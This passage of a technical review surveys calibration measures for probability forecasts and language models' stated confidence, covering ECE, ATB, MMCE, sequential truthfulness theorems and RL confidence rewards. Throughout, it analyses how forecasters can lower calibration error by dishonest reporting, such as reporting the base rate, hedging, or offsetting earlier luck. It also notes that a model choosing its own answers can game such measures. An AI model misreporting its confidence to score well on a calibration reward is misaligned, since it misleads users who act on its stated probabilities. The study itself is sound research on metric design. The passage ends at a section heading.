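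On image datasets, choosing the version this way gave a lower test log loss than choosing it by raw log loss and then applying temperature scaling. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but results on smaller datasets were noisier. The method matters most when training passes over the same data many times, which is still common in fine-tuning language models.

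### Measuring calibration by what recalibration saves

Ferrer and Ramos apply similar reasoning to evaluation. They would judge a finished system only by a proper score, and use calibration during development to decide whether the system needs a recalibration step. To compute their measure, calibration loss, they fit a recalibration method on cases outside the test set, or by cross-validation, and subtract the score after recalibration from the score before it.

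They divide log loss by the log loss of always reporting the class frequencies, so a value above 1 means the system does worse than the base rate. In the running example, the overconfident reporter scores 0.715 and the informed one 0.695. Recalibration removes 2.8% of the overconfident reporter's loss.

The table gives some of their results. For systems with more than two categories, ECE covers only the top answer.

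| System | Normalized log loss | After recalibration | Share removed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentiment of film reviews | 1.073 | 0.404 | 62.4% | 34.8% |
| Forensic voice comparison | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, RepVGG | 0.092 | 0.074 | 19.9% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.8% | 5.6% |

The voice comparison system did much worse than the base rate before recalibration and was nearly perfect afterwards, but its ECE was only 8.6%. Recalibration hardly improved the CIFAR-100 network, even though its ECE was 5.6%. On CIFAR-10, the uncorrected RepVGG network scored 0.092, better than the recalibrated ResNet-20's 0.101, so choosing the better-calibrated of the two would have given worse probabilities.

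Ferrer and Ramos also show that the absolute gap in ECE cannot be the calibration term of any proper score. For such a term, the best constant report for several groups is always their average frequency, whereas the median minimizes average absolute distance. Suppose 60% of questions have a 0.9 chance of a right answer and 40% have a 0.3 chance, so the base rate is 0.66 and the median is 0.9. A constant report of 0.66 is on average 0.288 away from the true chances, but a constant report of 0.9 is only 0.24 away.

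Calibration loss depends on the recalibration method. In their simulations, temperature scaling missed errors caused by wrong class frequencies, and histogram binning fitted to small samples made good probabilities worse, which gave a negative calibration loss. Their argument is convincing for choosing between systems, but their advice to leave calibration out of evaluation goes a little too far, because a user who cannot recalibrate a system still needs to know whether events it gives a probability of 0.9 happen about 90% of the time.

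### The case for keeping a calibration term

Those who train on calibration terms can reply that their weights are too small to cause the reversals above. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022), found that weights λ from 0.001 to 0.2 gave a good balance between accuracy and calibration error. Their kernel estimate differs from the measures used here, so the thresholds do not carry over exactly. Still, 0.2 is far below the weight of 3.8 at which ECE reverses the ranking in the running example.

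Even a small weight on the calibration term can have an effect when a network has memorized its training data. Log loss then has almost no gradient left, since nearly every training answer is right and is assigned a probability near 1. The calibration term can still reduce overconfidence, particularly with interleaved training, which *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024) describes as an alternative to using the same data for both terms. This argument for adding the term is sound, because the theory favouring log loss alone concerns the population, while the overconfidence comes from fitting the training set.

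It is less clear that restraining confidence during training achieves more than recalibrating afterwards. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* analyses label smoothing and related penalties and concludes that they mainly lower the predicted category's confidence and raise the others. Temperature scaling can do much the same without retraining. Berta and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changing the training loss improved calibration before recalibration but not after it. The kernel loss that Marx and colleagues tested on numerical outcomes is stronger evidence for adding a calibration term, because it improved log loss on new data and recalibration mostly did not.

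A developer who wants a calibration term can guard against most of the dangers by choosing its weight λ to minimize held-out log loss or Brier score, measured after any recalibration the finished system will use. If the term has pushed the reported probabilities closer together, the held-out score gets worse and the developer can reduce λ. Choosing λ for the lowest ECE among models of similar accuracy does not give this protection.

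## 2025: Calibration measures that do not punish honest reports on a finite sample

In the population, the informed reporter and the base-rate reporter both have an ECE of zero. On a finite test set, the base-rate reporter has the lower ECE on average.

Suppose the test set has 100 questions, 50 from each half of the running example. The earlier formula for sampling noise, 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives the informed reporter an average gap of 0.034 on the stronger half and 0.052 on the weaker, so its expected ECE is about 0.043 (0.042 by an exact binomial calculation). The base-rate reporter has a single group of 100. The number of right answers in it has a variance of 50 × 0.09 + 50 × 0.21 = 15, so the standard deviation is 3.9 answers, or 0.039 of the group, and the expected ECE is 0.8 × 0.039 = 0.031.

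The base-rate reporter can get a lower ECE because chance errors in the two halves can cancel. If the model gets 47 of the 50 stronger questions and 13 of the 50 weaker ones right, the frequencies are 0.94 and 0.26, and the informed reporter has an ECE of 0.04. The base-rate reporter has an ECE of zero because 60 of the 100 answers are right, which matches the base rate it reports. When both halves deviate in the same direction, the two reporters get the same ECE. So with 50 questions of each kind, the informed reporter never gets a lower ECE than the base-rate reporter, and it gets a higher one on about 36% of samples.

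### Averaging the reports never raises the error

The penalty for honesty grows with the number of different reports. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so that no two cases share one. An honest forecaster then uses each report only once, and the observed frequency for that report is either 0 or 1. Each report differs from its observed frequency by at least 1/3, and the expected ECE is 0.48 however large the sample. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.004 on 10,000 cases. Even a constant report of 0.55, which is miscalibrated, has a much lower expected ECE than the honest reports.

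Binning reduces the penalty on honest reports but does not remove it. Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, consider true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 1,000 cases, honest reports have an expected binned ECE of about 0.03 with ten bins and 0.10 with a hundred. Always reporting 0.5 gives about 0.01 with either number of bins, because all the reports fall into one bin.

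Hartline and colleagues prove that this is general. For any list of reports and any list of outcomes, replacing every report with the average report never raises ECE, binned ECE, smooth calibration error or the distance to calibration. This holds for each sample, not just on average across samples, and the forecaster needs to know only its own reports, not the base rate.

The proof is short. Let r̄ be the average report and ȳ the share of cases in which the event happened. Under all four measures, a constant report of r̄ has an error of |r̄ − ȳ|, and the original reports cannot have less:

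- For ECE, with or without bins, the signed gaps average to r̄ − ȳ, and dropping their signs can only increase the average.
- For smooth calibration error, the allowed adjustments include the constants 1 and −1, which already give |r̄ − ȳ|.
- For the distance to calibration, any calibrated set of reports must average ȳ, so the reports have to move by at least |r̄ − ȳ| on average.

Some of these measures penalize honest reports less than others. Hartline and colleagues observe that smooth calibration error is approximately truthful when the forecaster makes all its reports before seeing any outcome. In that setting, the error of honest reports is at most a constant factor larger than that of the best dishonest ones.

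### Three requirements

Hartline and colleagues want a calibration measure to be truthful, complete and sound. It is truthful if, for independent outcomes with any true probabilities, no reports have a lower expected error than those probabilities. It is complete if the expected error of every calibrated forecaster goes to zero as the sample grows, and sound if the expected error of every miscalibrated forecaster does not.

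| Measure | Truthful | Complete | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE without bins | No | No | Yes |
| Smooth calibration error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brier score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squared gap between average report and overall frequency | Yes | Yes | No |

The Brier score fails completeness because even a calibrated forecaster gets a positive expected error when the outcomes are uncertain. The last measure fails soundness because it depends only on the overall average, so a forecaster who swaps the forecasts for the two halves of the running example gets an expected error close to zero. According to Hartline and colleagues, no calibration measure known before 2025 met all three conditions.

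### Squared errors without division by bin size

Their repair starts from the squared version of binned ECE. For a bin with n of the T cases, the bin's share of the cases times its squared average gap is

(1/(T n)) × (sum of r − y in the bin)²

An honest forecaster's sum differs from zero only by chance, and its expected square is the sum of p(1 − p) over the bin. Dividing by n gives the bin's average variance, so each additional bin adds another average variance to the total. In the 100-question example, the informed reporter has an expected error of (0.09 + 0.21)/100 = 0.0030. The base-rate reporter merges the two groups into one bin, which halves the expected error to 0.15/100 = 0.0015.

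The repair is to leave out the division by n:

error = (1/T²) × sum over bins of (sum of r − y in the bin)²

To see why this works, write each bin's sum of r − y as the sum of r − p minus the sum of y − p. The first part is fixed once the forecaster has reported. The second has mean zero, and because the outcomes are independent, its variance is the sum of the separate variances. Therefore

expected error = (1/T²) × sum over bins of (sum of r − p in the bin)² + (1/T²) × sum over all cases of p(1 − p)

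The last term is the same however the cases are binned, so a forecaster gains nothing by merging groups. The first term is never negative, and honest reports make it zero. The bins may depend on the reports in any way, and may be random, as long as they do not depend on the outcomes.

The informed and the base-rate reporter now both have an expected error of 15/100² = 0.0015. The overconfident reporter predicts 2.5 too many right answers on the stronger half and 2.5 too few on the weaker half, which adds 2 × 2.5²/100² = 0.00125 to the expected error.

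The argument holds only if outcomes are independent. In the earlier example of ten questions, the model had enough information to establish that exactly six of its answers were right, but not whether four or five of them were in the stronger group. Honest reports of 0.9 and 0.3 are then off by half an answer in each group, for an error of 2 × 0.5²/10² = 0.005, while reporting 0.6 throughout guarantees zero error. So the repaired measure still rewards reporting the base rate when the model has information about how its errors are connected. Gokul and colleagues also prove that no measure can exactly meet all three conditions if the forecaster sees earlier outcomes before making its next report.

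The usual squared error is truthful if every bin holds the same number of cases and the evaluator breaks ties at random, because n is then constant. Random tie-breaking also removes the base-rate reporter's advantage. With ten bins of ten questions, its forecasts of 0.6 fall into bins with different mixtures of strong and weak questions. Its expected error, without division by n, is 0.0023, compared with 0.0015 for the informed reporter.

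### The averaged two-bin error

Truthfulness does not make a measure sound, as the single-bin version shows. Hartline and colleagues obtain soundness with only two bins by moving the boundary between them. Their averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) takes these steps:

1. Draw a threshold q evenly from 0 to 1, and separate the reports below q from the rest.
2. Add up r − y on each side, square the two sums, add the squares and divide by T².
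3. Average the result over all thresholds.

Suppose a model answers two questions, has true chances of 0.25 and 0.75 of being right, and reports those chances honestly. If it gets the first wrong and the second right, the errors r − y are 0.25 and −0.25. A random threshold falls between the two reports with probability 0.5. It then separates the errors and gives (0.0625 + 0.0625)/4 = 0.031. Any other threshold keeps the errors together, and they cancel to 0. ATB is therefore 0.5 × 0.031 ≈ 0.016. The table covers all four outcomes and compares honest reports with a constant 0.5.

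| Right answers | Probability | ATB, honest | ATB, constant | Smooth error, honest | Smooth error, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Both | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Only the likelier | 9/16 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Only the less likely | 1/16 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.234 | 0.188 |

Smooth calibration error is lower for the constant report than for honest reports, while the expected ATB is the same for both. Exaggerating the reports to 0.15 and 0.85 raises the expected ATB to 0.097.

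ATB is easy to compute by sorting the reports and keeping a running sum. It also works well as a test for miscalibration. A calibrated forecaster's expected ATB is at most 1/(4T), so the measured ATB is at most 1/T at least three quarters of the time. A forecaster whose distance from calibration exceeds a constant multiple of 1/√T usually scores above 2/T. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test can detect errors of a smaller order.

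### Squared MMCE is truthful too

ATB has a second form that connects it to MMCE. When the squared sums are multiplied out, two cases contribute the product of their errors whenever they fall on the same side of the threshold. A random threshold separates reports r and r′ with probability |r − r′|, so

ATB = (1/T²) × sum over all i and j of (rᵢ − yᵢ)(rⱼ − yⱼ)(1 − |rᵢ − rⱼ|)

This is the batch formula for squared MMCE with the kernel 1 − |r − r′| in place of the exponential one. The variance argument does not depend on which of the two kernels is used. For two different cases, independence lets the true probabilities replace the outcomes in the expectation. For a case paired with itself, the kernel equals 1 and the expected square is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The total is

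expected squared MMCE = squared MMCE with p in place of y + (1/T²) × sum of p(1 − p)

The first term is never negative, by the defining property of a kernel, and honest reports make it zero. So the unweighted squared MMCE of 2018 is truthful for independent outcomes, and with the Laplacian kernel it is also complete and sound. This is an inference from the algebra, and none of the papers discussed here states it as a theorem. Gokul and colleagues come closest by proving that an honest forecaster's expected squared kernel error is a sum of variances divided by T², but they do not say that the measure is truthful. If the inference is right, Hartline and colleagues went too far in writing that no truthful calibration measure was known. Their averaging theorem does not cover kernel measures.

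Two common changes to squared MMCE can make it penalize honest reports. The first is taking the square root, as most training losses do. In the two-question example, the expected MMCE is 0.272 for honest reports and 0.188 for a constant 0.5, although the expected squares are equal. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* lists the Laplacian kernel error as not proper, which is correct for the unsquared version.

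The second is to leave out the pairs of each case with itself, which gives an unbiased estimate of the population value. Gruber and Buettner mention that such an estimate can be negative, and a forecaster can exploit this. On the test set with 50 questions of each kind, honest reports have an expected value of zero and the base-rate reporter gets −0.0009. The self-pairs bias the estimate, but they also penalize the base-rate reporter for missing each question's true chance.

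### How little truthful measures pay for knowledge

A truthful measure can allow ties, and under ATB the base-rate reporter can still tie with the informed one on a fixed list of questions by always reporting the average true chance on that list. If the evaluator draws the questions at random, the list might have 55 strong and 45 weak questions and an average of 0.63, so a reporter who always reports 0.6 is slightly off. Hartline and colleagues prove that with random draws ATB is strictly truthful, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize its expected value.

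The size of the advantage follows from their analysis. For T cases drawn independently,

expected ATB = Brier score / T + (1 − 1/T) × population ATB

where both quantities on the right are population averages. With a single case, ATB is simply the Brier score. As T grows, the Brier score's share shrinks and the pure calibration measure takes over. For a calibrated forecaster the last term is zero, so the informed reporter has an expected ATB of 0.15/T and the base-rate reporter 0.24/T. The difference, 0.09/T, is the informed reporter's resolution divided by the sample size.

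The overconfident reporter has a population ATB of 0.000875. The table shows expected ATB multiplied by 1,000.

| Questions | Informed | Overconfident | Base-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.89 | 0.024 |

With more than 101 questions, ATB ranks the base-rate reporter ahead of the overconfident one, as population ECE does. This happens because T times ATB equals the Brier score plus T − 1 times a calibration error. ATB therefore acts like a training objective that adds a calibration term to a proper score, with a weight λ that grows with the test set. This is unavoidable for a complete measure, because if every calibrated forecaster's error must go to zero, the reward for being better informed must go to zero too.

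A larger test set doesn't make the difference in ATB between the informed and the base-rate reporter easier to detect, because the random variation in ATB also shrinks in proportion to 1/T. A normal approximation suggests that the base-rate reporter gets the lower ATB on about 45% of large test sets, whatever their size. Under the Brier score, the difference is 0.09, which is almost four times its standard error on 100 questions.

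Truthfulness also does not make ATB safe to train on. A truthful calibration measure has its lowest expected value at the true probabilities, but moving towards them can still raise the error. Suppose, as before, that the model reports 0.6 + 0.3s on the stronger half and 0.6 − 0.3s on the weaker half. Its population ATB is 0.027s(1 − s)², which is zero at the base rate (s = 0) and at the truth (s = 1), with a peak at s = 1/3. The Brier term pulls the model away from the base rate, but its strength is only proportional to 1/T. With random batches of eight or more questions, the calibration term is stronger, so the base rate becomes a local minimum. For squared MMCE with its usual kernel, four questions are enough to make the base rate a local minimum.

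### Choosing among many classes

Lu and colleagues extend the method to classifiers with more than two categories. The simple way is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question, compute a truthful error for each, and average the errors. Reporting the true probabilities minimizes each error and therefore the average.

The more common practice is to check only the category with the highest reported probability, which can break truthfulness because the classifier chooses which event is checked. Suppose there are ten categories, and in every case one has a true probability of 0.5, another 0.4 and a third 0.1. An honest classifier names the first with 50% confidence. The outcome has a variance of 0.25, so the expected error on n cases is 0.25/n. Another classifier reports 10% for every category. If its tie-breaking rule picks the third category, its answer is right 10% of the time,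 matching its confidence, and its expected error is only 0.09/n.

Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the share of wrong answers divided by n. If the chosen answer has a chance q of being right and the stated confidence is q, the expected error is now (1 − q²)/n. That is 0.75/n for the honest classifier and 0.99/n for the other, so choosing the most likely answer gives the lowest expected error. A language model that picks its own answer and then states a confidence needs the same correction if training can change the answer.

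They also prove that every truthful measure respects refinement, DeGroot and Fienberg's way of comparing calibrated forecasters. If one calibrated forecaster's reports are enough to imitate another's, the first forecaster's expected error is no higher than the second's. This holds for any number of bins, whereas changing the number of bins can reverse the ranking from ordinary binned ECE.

To test this, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned nine image classifiers on CIFAR-100, saved many versions of each during training, and applied temperature scaling to all of them. They then computed the rank correlation between each version's share of wrong answers and its calibration error on 5,000 test images. A correlation of 1 means the versions rank in the same order on both measures. The table gives the results for 40 training runs of one small network on different amounts of data.

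| Calibration error | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ECE, top answer | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Squared error, top answer, uncorrected | 0.97 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| Squared error, top answer, corrected | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Squared error, averaged over categories | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With the usual ECE, more accurate versions look better calibrated with 2,000 bins and slightly worse calibrated with five. The category average's ranking hardly changes between 20 bins and five. Lu and colleagues describe both truthful measures as stable, but this overstates the stability of the corrected one, whose correlation drops to 0.27. Across all nine networks, its correlation fell less, from 1.00 to 0.75, while that of the usual ECE fell from 0.97 to 0.60.

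Agreement with accuracy is an odd goal for a calibration measure. The truthful measures agree with it here because temperature scaling had removed most of the miscalibration, leaving largely a proper score divided by the number of images. An evaluator who wants that ranking can compute the proper score directly, without choosing bins. The 2,000-bin column shows a similar effect even for the usual ECE. With so many bins for 5,000 images, the measured error is mostly sampling noise, and less accurate networks have more of it.

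Lu and colleagues limit their claims to models that are already nearly calibrated. They say the guarantee may fail for language models that have undergone instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because miscalibration can then outweigh differences in knowledge, as it did for the overconfident reporter.

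## 2024 to 2026: Forecasts made one after another

ATB and the other truthful measures of 2025 assume that a forecaster makes every report before seeing any outcome. This fits a model answering a fixed set of test questions, but a weather forecaster learns whether it rained today before forecasting tomorrow's weather. The proof that ATB is truthful requires that reports not depend on chance variation in the outcomes. A forecaster who has seen earlier outcomes can choose later reports whose errors cancel the errors that chance produced earlier.

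### Balancing earlier luck

Suppose a forecaster knows the probabilities of 30 events. Each of the first ten is a fair coin landing heads, the next ten certainly won't happen, and the last ten certainly will. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 for each of the first ten, 0 for each of the next ten, and 1 for each of the last ten.

If seven of the tosses come up heads, the honest forecaster's reports of 0.5 have an observed frequency of 0.7. A third of all the reports then have a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.067. A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the tosses, but after seeing seven heads they report 0.5 for four of the events that they know won't happen. Seven of the 14 events with that report then happen, and the ECE is zero. If fewer than five tosses had come up heads, the forecaster would have reported 0.5 for some of the events that are certain to happen instead. Ten events of each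 kind are enough to balance any result of the tosses.

| Forecaster | Expected ECE | Expected ATB | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.041 | 0.0028 | 0.083 |
| Strategic | 0 | 0 | 0.104 |

With 3,000 events instead of 30, the honest forecaster's expected ECE is 0.0042. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of events, while the strategic forecaster's expected ECE is zero for every T.

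In the original example, from *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, each toss comes just before one impossible event and one certain event, so the forecaster can correct for each toss immediately. Gokul and colleagues rearrange the events into three blocks. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* also gives a harsher version in which every coin has a slightly different bias. An honest forecaster then reports a different probability for each toss and has an ECE of at least 1/12 however long the sequence is, while a strategic forecaster who reports 0.5 for every toss can still reach an ECE of zero.

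In an earlier example, a model lowered its ECE by reporting 0.7 for an answer it had identified as wrong. This worked only because of how its previous answers had turned out. A sequential forecaster sees earlier outcomes before making each new forecast, so it can limit its misreporting to cases where that lowers its ECE.

Events whose outcomes are certain make balancing easy, but a forecaster can balance errors without them. Suppose the events are 10,000 fair coin tosses, and the first 5,000 include 2,540 heads, 40 more than expected. The forecaster has reported 0.5 so far and switches to 0.52. Each further toss reduces the surplus by 0.02 on average, so it disappears after about 2,000 tosses. Smooth calibration error treats 0.50 and 0.52 as nearly the same report, so the errors almost cancel. ECE groups the two reports separately and would not reward this. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*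 proves that a refined version of the strategy works for all independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

### Scoring a random half of the events

As a remedy, the paper proposes subsampled smooth calibration error, which keeps the forecaster from knowing which errors will count. It selects each event with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error of the selected events, and averages the result over all possible selections. A false report can cancel an earlier error only in selections that include both.

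In the 30-event example, the honest forecaster has an expected error of 0.029 and the strategic one 0.023. Honesty is still penalized, but only by a factor of 1.28, which approaches √2 in longer sequences. Without the subsampling, the strategic forecaster's error is zero, so the honest forecaster's error is larger than any multiple of it.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* proves that the new measure is complete, sound and truthful up to a constant factor, even if the outcomes depend on each other. The constant in the proof is above 250, so the theorem's guarantee is much weaker than the result in the example.

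A cruder way to get a constant factor is to add 1/√T to the smooth calibration error. No strategy can then score much better than honest forecasting, but a forecaster who reports only 0 and 1 and is always right would have a positive error.

The guarantee also fails if the forecasts influence the events. Suppose the first event is a fair coin toss. If the forecaster reports 0 for it, none of the later events will happen; otherwise, they are all fair tosses. Reporting 0 throughout gives an error of order 1/T, compared with 1/√T for honest reports. The paper describes this example as contrived, but the example shows that a forecaster who can influence events can lower the error by making them more predictable.

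### Guarantees for people who act on forecasts

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, also require that a low error guarantee low regret to anyone who acts on the forecasts. Regret here is how much better the person would have done by acting on the best constant forecast. Qiao and Zhao prove that no complete measure with this guarantee is even approximately truthful in every sequence.

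The proof uses events whose true probabilities are all very close to 0.5. If an event happens, the next event's probability is slightly higher, and if it does not, slightly lower. The size of the change halves each time.

| Event | True probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Happens |
| 2 | 0.505 | Does not happen |
| 3 | 0.5025 | Does not happen |
| 4 | 0.50125 | Happens |

The next probability is 0.501875. Every event with a probability below 0.501875 happened, and every event with a higher one did not. A person who acts only on forecasts above 0.501875 is therefore wrong every time, although each forecast was the true probability. Some threshold has this property however long the sequence is, so the honest forecaster's error never shrinks towards zero, whereas the error from always reporting 0.5 does if the changes are small enough.

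After 50 events, the changes in the example are smaller than 10⁻¹⁷, and no real forecaster knows probabilities that precisely. Qiao and Zhao show that random noise in the true probabilities removes most of the conflict. Their measure, step calibration, adds up the errors r − y of all events with reports at or below a threshold, then takes the largest absolute total over all thresholds. They apply it to random halves of the events, as before. If the noise has size c, honest reports score within a factor of about √(log(1/c)) of the best strategy, apart from a small added term. For independent events, the factor is constant even without noise.

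Qiao and Zhao also find that a measure based only on regret can reward hedging. An existing measure, U-calibration, is the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule. Honest reports minimize the expected score under each rule separately, but the rule that gives the largest regret depends on the outcomes.

In the running example, suppose the informed reporter moves its reports from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.75 and 0.45. A user who acts on answers with at least a 40% chance of being right will now act on the weaker half, where only 30% are right. That decision is worse, but the user has no regret because a constant forecast of 0.6 would have led to it too. The honest report of 0.3, by contrast, can cause regret through bad luck. If 32% of the weaker answers turn out right, a user with a threshold of 31% would have done better with the constant forecast.

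On a large sample, the hedged reports almost always have a U-calibration error of zero, while the honest reports have an error of order 1/√T. Subsampling does not change this. Step calibration does penalize the hedged reports, because their errors on the weaker half add up to 0.15 per question.

### Why exact truthfulness is impossible

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* left open whether a sequential measure could be complete, sound and exactly truthful. Gokul and colleagues proved that none can be, even if the outcomes are independent and the forecaster knows every probability.

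They begin with measures that ignore the order of the events. A forecaster gives the probability of heads for each of n fair coin tosses, then the probability of each of n events that are certain to happen. The tosses all come up tails with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In that case, an honest forecaster has reported 0.5 for n events that didn't happen and 1 for n events that did. A strategic forecaster reports honestly unless all n tosses come up tails, and then reports 0.5 for the certain events too. Half of the 2n events forecast at 0.5 then happen, so the record looks perfectly calibrated.

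A complete and sound measure should score that record as better when n is large. With ten tosses, the case has probability 1/1,024, and the strategic forecaster's ECE in it is 0 instead of 0.25. The two forecasters agree in every other case, so the strategic one has the lower expected error.

This is not yet a full proof, because completeness and soundness concern averages over random samples and a measure could take order into account. The general proof compares two ways of generating pairs of reports and outcomes. Both toss a fair coin for each outcome. The calibrated source always gives the report 0.5. The miscalibrated source gives 0.5 with every outcome of 0 and 1 with every outcome of 1, so its reports of 0.5 never come true. The argument then runs as follows:

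1. For a long enough sequence, a complete and sound measure gives the miscalibrated source a higher expected error.
2. Start with a sequence entirely from the calibrated source, and replace its pairs one at a time, from the beginning, with pairs from the miscalibrated source. The expected error rises overall, so it must rise at some position m.
3. That replacement matters only if outcome m is 1, when it changes the report from 0.5 to 1. So there is some history of the first m − 1 pairs after which reporting 0.5 for an event that happens gives a lower expected error than reporting 1.
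4. Build a forecasting problem around that history. Events to which it assigns a report of 0.5 are fair tosses, and those with a report of 1 are certain. Event m is also certain, and all later events are fair tosses.
5. The forecaster is honest unless the first m − 1 outcomes match the history exactly, and in that case reports 0.5 for event m. The match has a positive probability, so this strategy beats honesty.

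The proof also shows that if the two sources' expected errors differ by Δ, some misreporting strategy gains at least 4Δ/(T × 2ᵀ). For 100 events and a difference of 0.25, that minimum is about 8 × 10⁻³³, far too small to influence anyone. Biased coins give a stronger bound for long sequences. For any c between 0 and 1, such as 0.99, the best possible gain eventually exceeds a constant times cᵀ, so no complete and sound measure can make the gain shrink exponentially.

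Weakening completeness and soundness does not help much. An appendix considers measures that need only distinguish right from wrong constant reports, but must be truthful even when outcomes depend on each other. If every event has an independent 3/4 chance, the error for always reporting 3/4 must be at least a third of the error for always reporting 1/2. The honest forecaster's error can therefore vanish only if the other forecaster's does too. Gokul and colleagues note that Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved closely related results in two 2026 manuscripts, one titled *No perfectly truthful sequential calibration measure*.

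### A threshold and a Brier score

Gokul and colleagues also construct a measure that comes close to the limit:

error = max(smooth calibration error − T^(−α), 0) + T^(−α) × Brier score

where α is a constant between 0 and 1/2. An honest forecaster's smooth calibration error is of order 1/√T, which is well below the threshold T^(−α) in a long sequence. The first part is therefore almost always zero for honest reports, and a strategic forecaster cannot get less than zero. The second part gives every strategy a minimum cost, because no forecaster can avoid the uncertainty of the events. Any remaining gain is tiny by comparison.

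For long sequences, the expected error of honest reports is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) times the lowest possible. If α is small, the excess over 1 shrinks almost exponentially as T grows. Both added terms also go to zero, so the measure remains complete and sound.

The construction also works with MMCE in place of smooth calibration error, and the guarantee can then be stated in numbers. With 10,000 events and α = 1/4, the threshold and the weight on the Brier score are both 0.1, and dishonest reporting can lower the expected error by at most about 0.004%. The table applies this version to the three reporters, ignoring sampling noise.

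| Events | Threshold and weight | Informed | Overconfident | Base-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0150 | 0.0153 | 0.0240 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.0236 | 0.0024 |

At 10,000 events, every entry is a tenth of the Brier score. The overconfident reporter's MMCE is 0.032, below the threshold, so the calibration part is zero for all three reporters. On its own, that part would be nearly truthful only because it gives all three the same score. It stays at zero for the overconfident reporter until there are nearly a million events. A larger α would reduce the number of events needed but weaken the guarantee of truthfulness.

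The repair thus relies on a proper score to distinguish the informed reporter from the base-rate reporter, as training objectives do when they add log loss to a calibration error. As with ATB, that score matters less as the sample grows. At 100 million events, the base-rate reporter ranks far ahead of the overconfident reporter.

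## 2025 to 2026: Calibration as a test and a reward for language models' stated confidence

A forecaster who can influence events can lower their calibration error by making the events more predictable. A language model that states its confidence always has this influence, because it is predicting whether its own answer is correct, and it chooses the answer. This matters most when developers use a measure of confidence as a training reward.

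### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Evaluations of stated confidence usually report ECE and the Brier score, and often AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

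In the running example, the informed reporter gives 0.9 to 75% of its right answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher report in 65.6% of pairs and the reports tie in 31.3%. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.656 + 0.156 = 0.81. The overconfident reporter also gets 0.81, because AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. The base-rate reporter gets 0.5 because it gives every answer the same report.

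Xia and colleagues computed all three measures in their simulation of 100,000 questions, which also included two other estimators. One always correctly identifies whether the answer is right. The other reports 1 with a probability equal to the question's chance of a right answer, and 0 otherwise.

| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows whether the answer is right | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
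| Reports the question's chance of a right answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Reports 1 or 0 at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always reports the average, 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The random estimator scores better than the constant one on AUROC because it reports 1 more often on easy questions. It scores worse on the Brier score because only two thirds of the answers it rates 1 are right, and one third of those it rates 0 are right too. Replacing its 1s and 0s with 2/3 and 1/3 would lower its Brier score to 0.22, better than the constant estimator's 0.25. AUROC therefore reflects information that recalibration could make usable, whereas the Brier score measures the reports as they stand. ECE adds a rough idea of how literally a user can take the numbers.

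A crude confidence estimator can still have a high AUROC. The estimator in the second row gives the same confidence to every answer to a question, even when two answers contradict each other, but its AUROC is 0.83. Xia and colleagues therefore propose also testing whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. This estimator scores zero on that test.

The same effect appears in real models. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on the BigMath collection of math problems. One version had an AUROC of 0.82 on the whole test set, but 0.68 on the easy problems, 0.72 on the medium ones and 0.71 on the hard ones. Part of the overall figure reflects the model's ability to tell easy problems from hard ones.

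Their results also include a case in which the less informative model has the lower ECE. Two versions, trained with different rewards, each answered 66.8% of the BigMath test questions correctly. The first had an ECE of 0.024 and the second 0.047, but the second had a better Brier score (0.143 against 0.153) and AUROC (0.85 against 0.82).

A useful baseline for such figures is a model whose stated confidence always equals its overall accuracy, a. Its Brier score is a(1 − a), which is 0.222 for these two versions. Both versions score well below 0.222, which is better. Published tables rarely include this baseline, but readers can compute it from the accuracy.

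### What a reward for a small gap elicits

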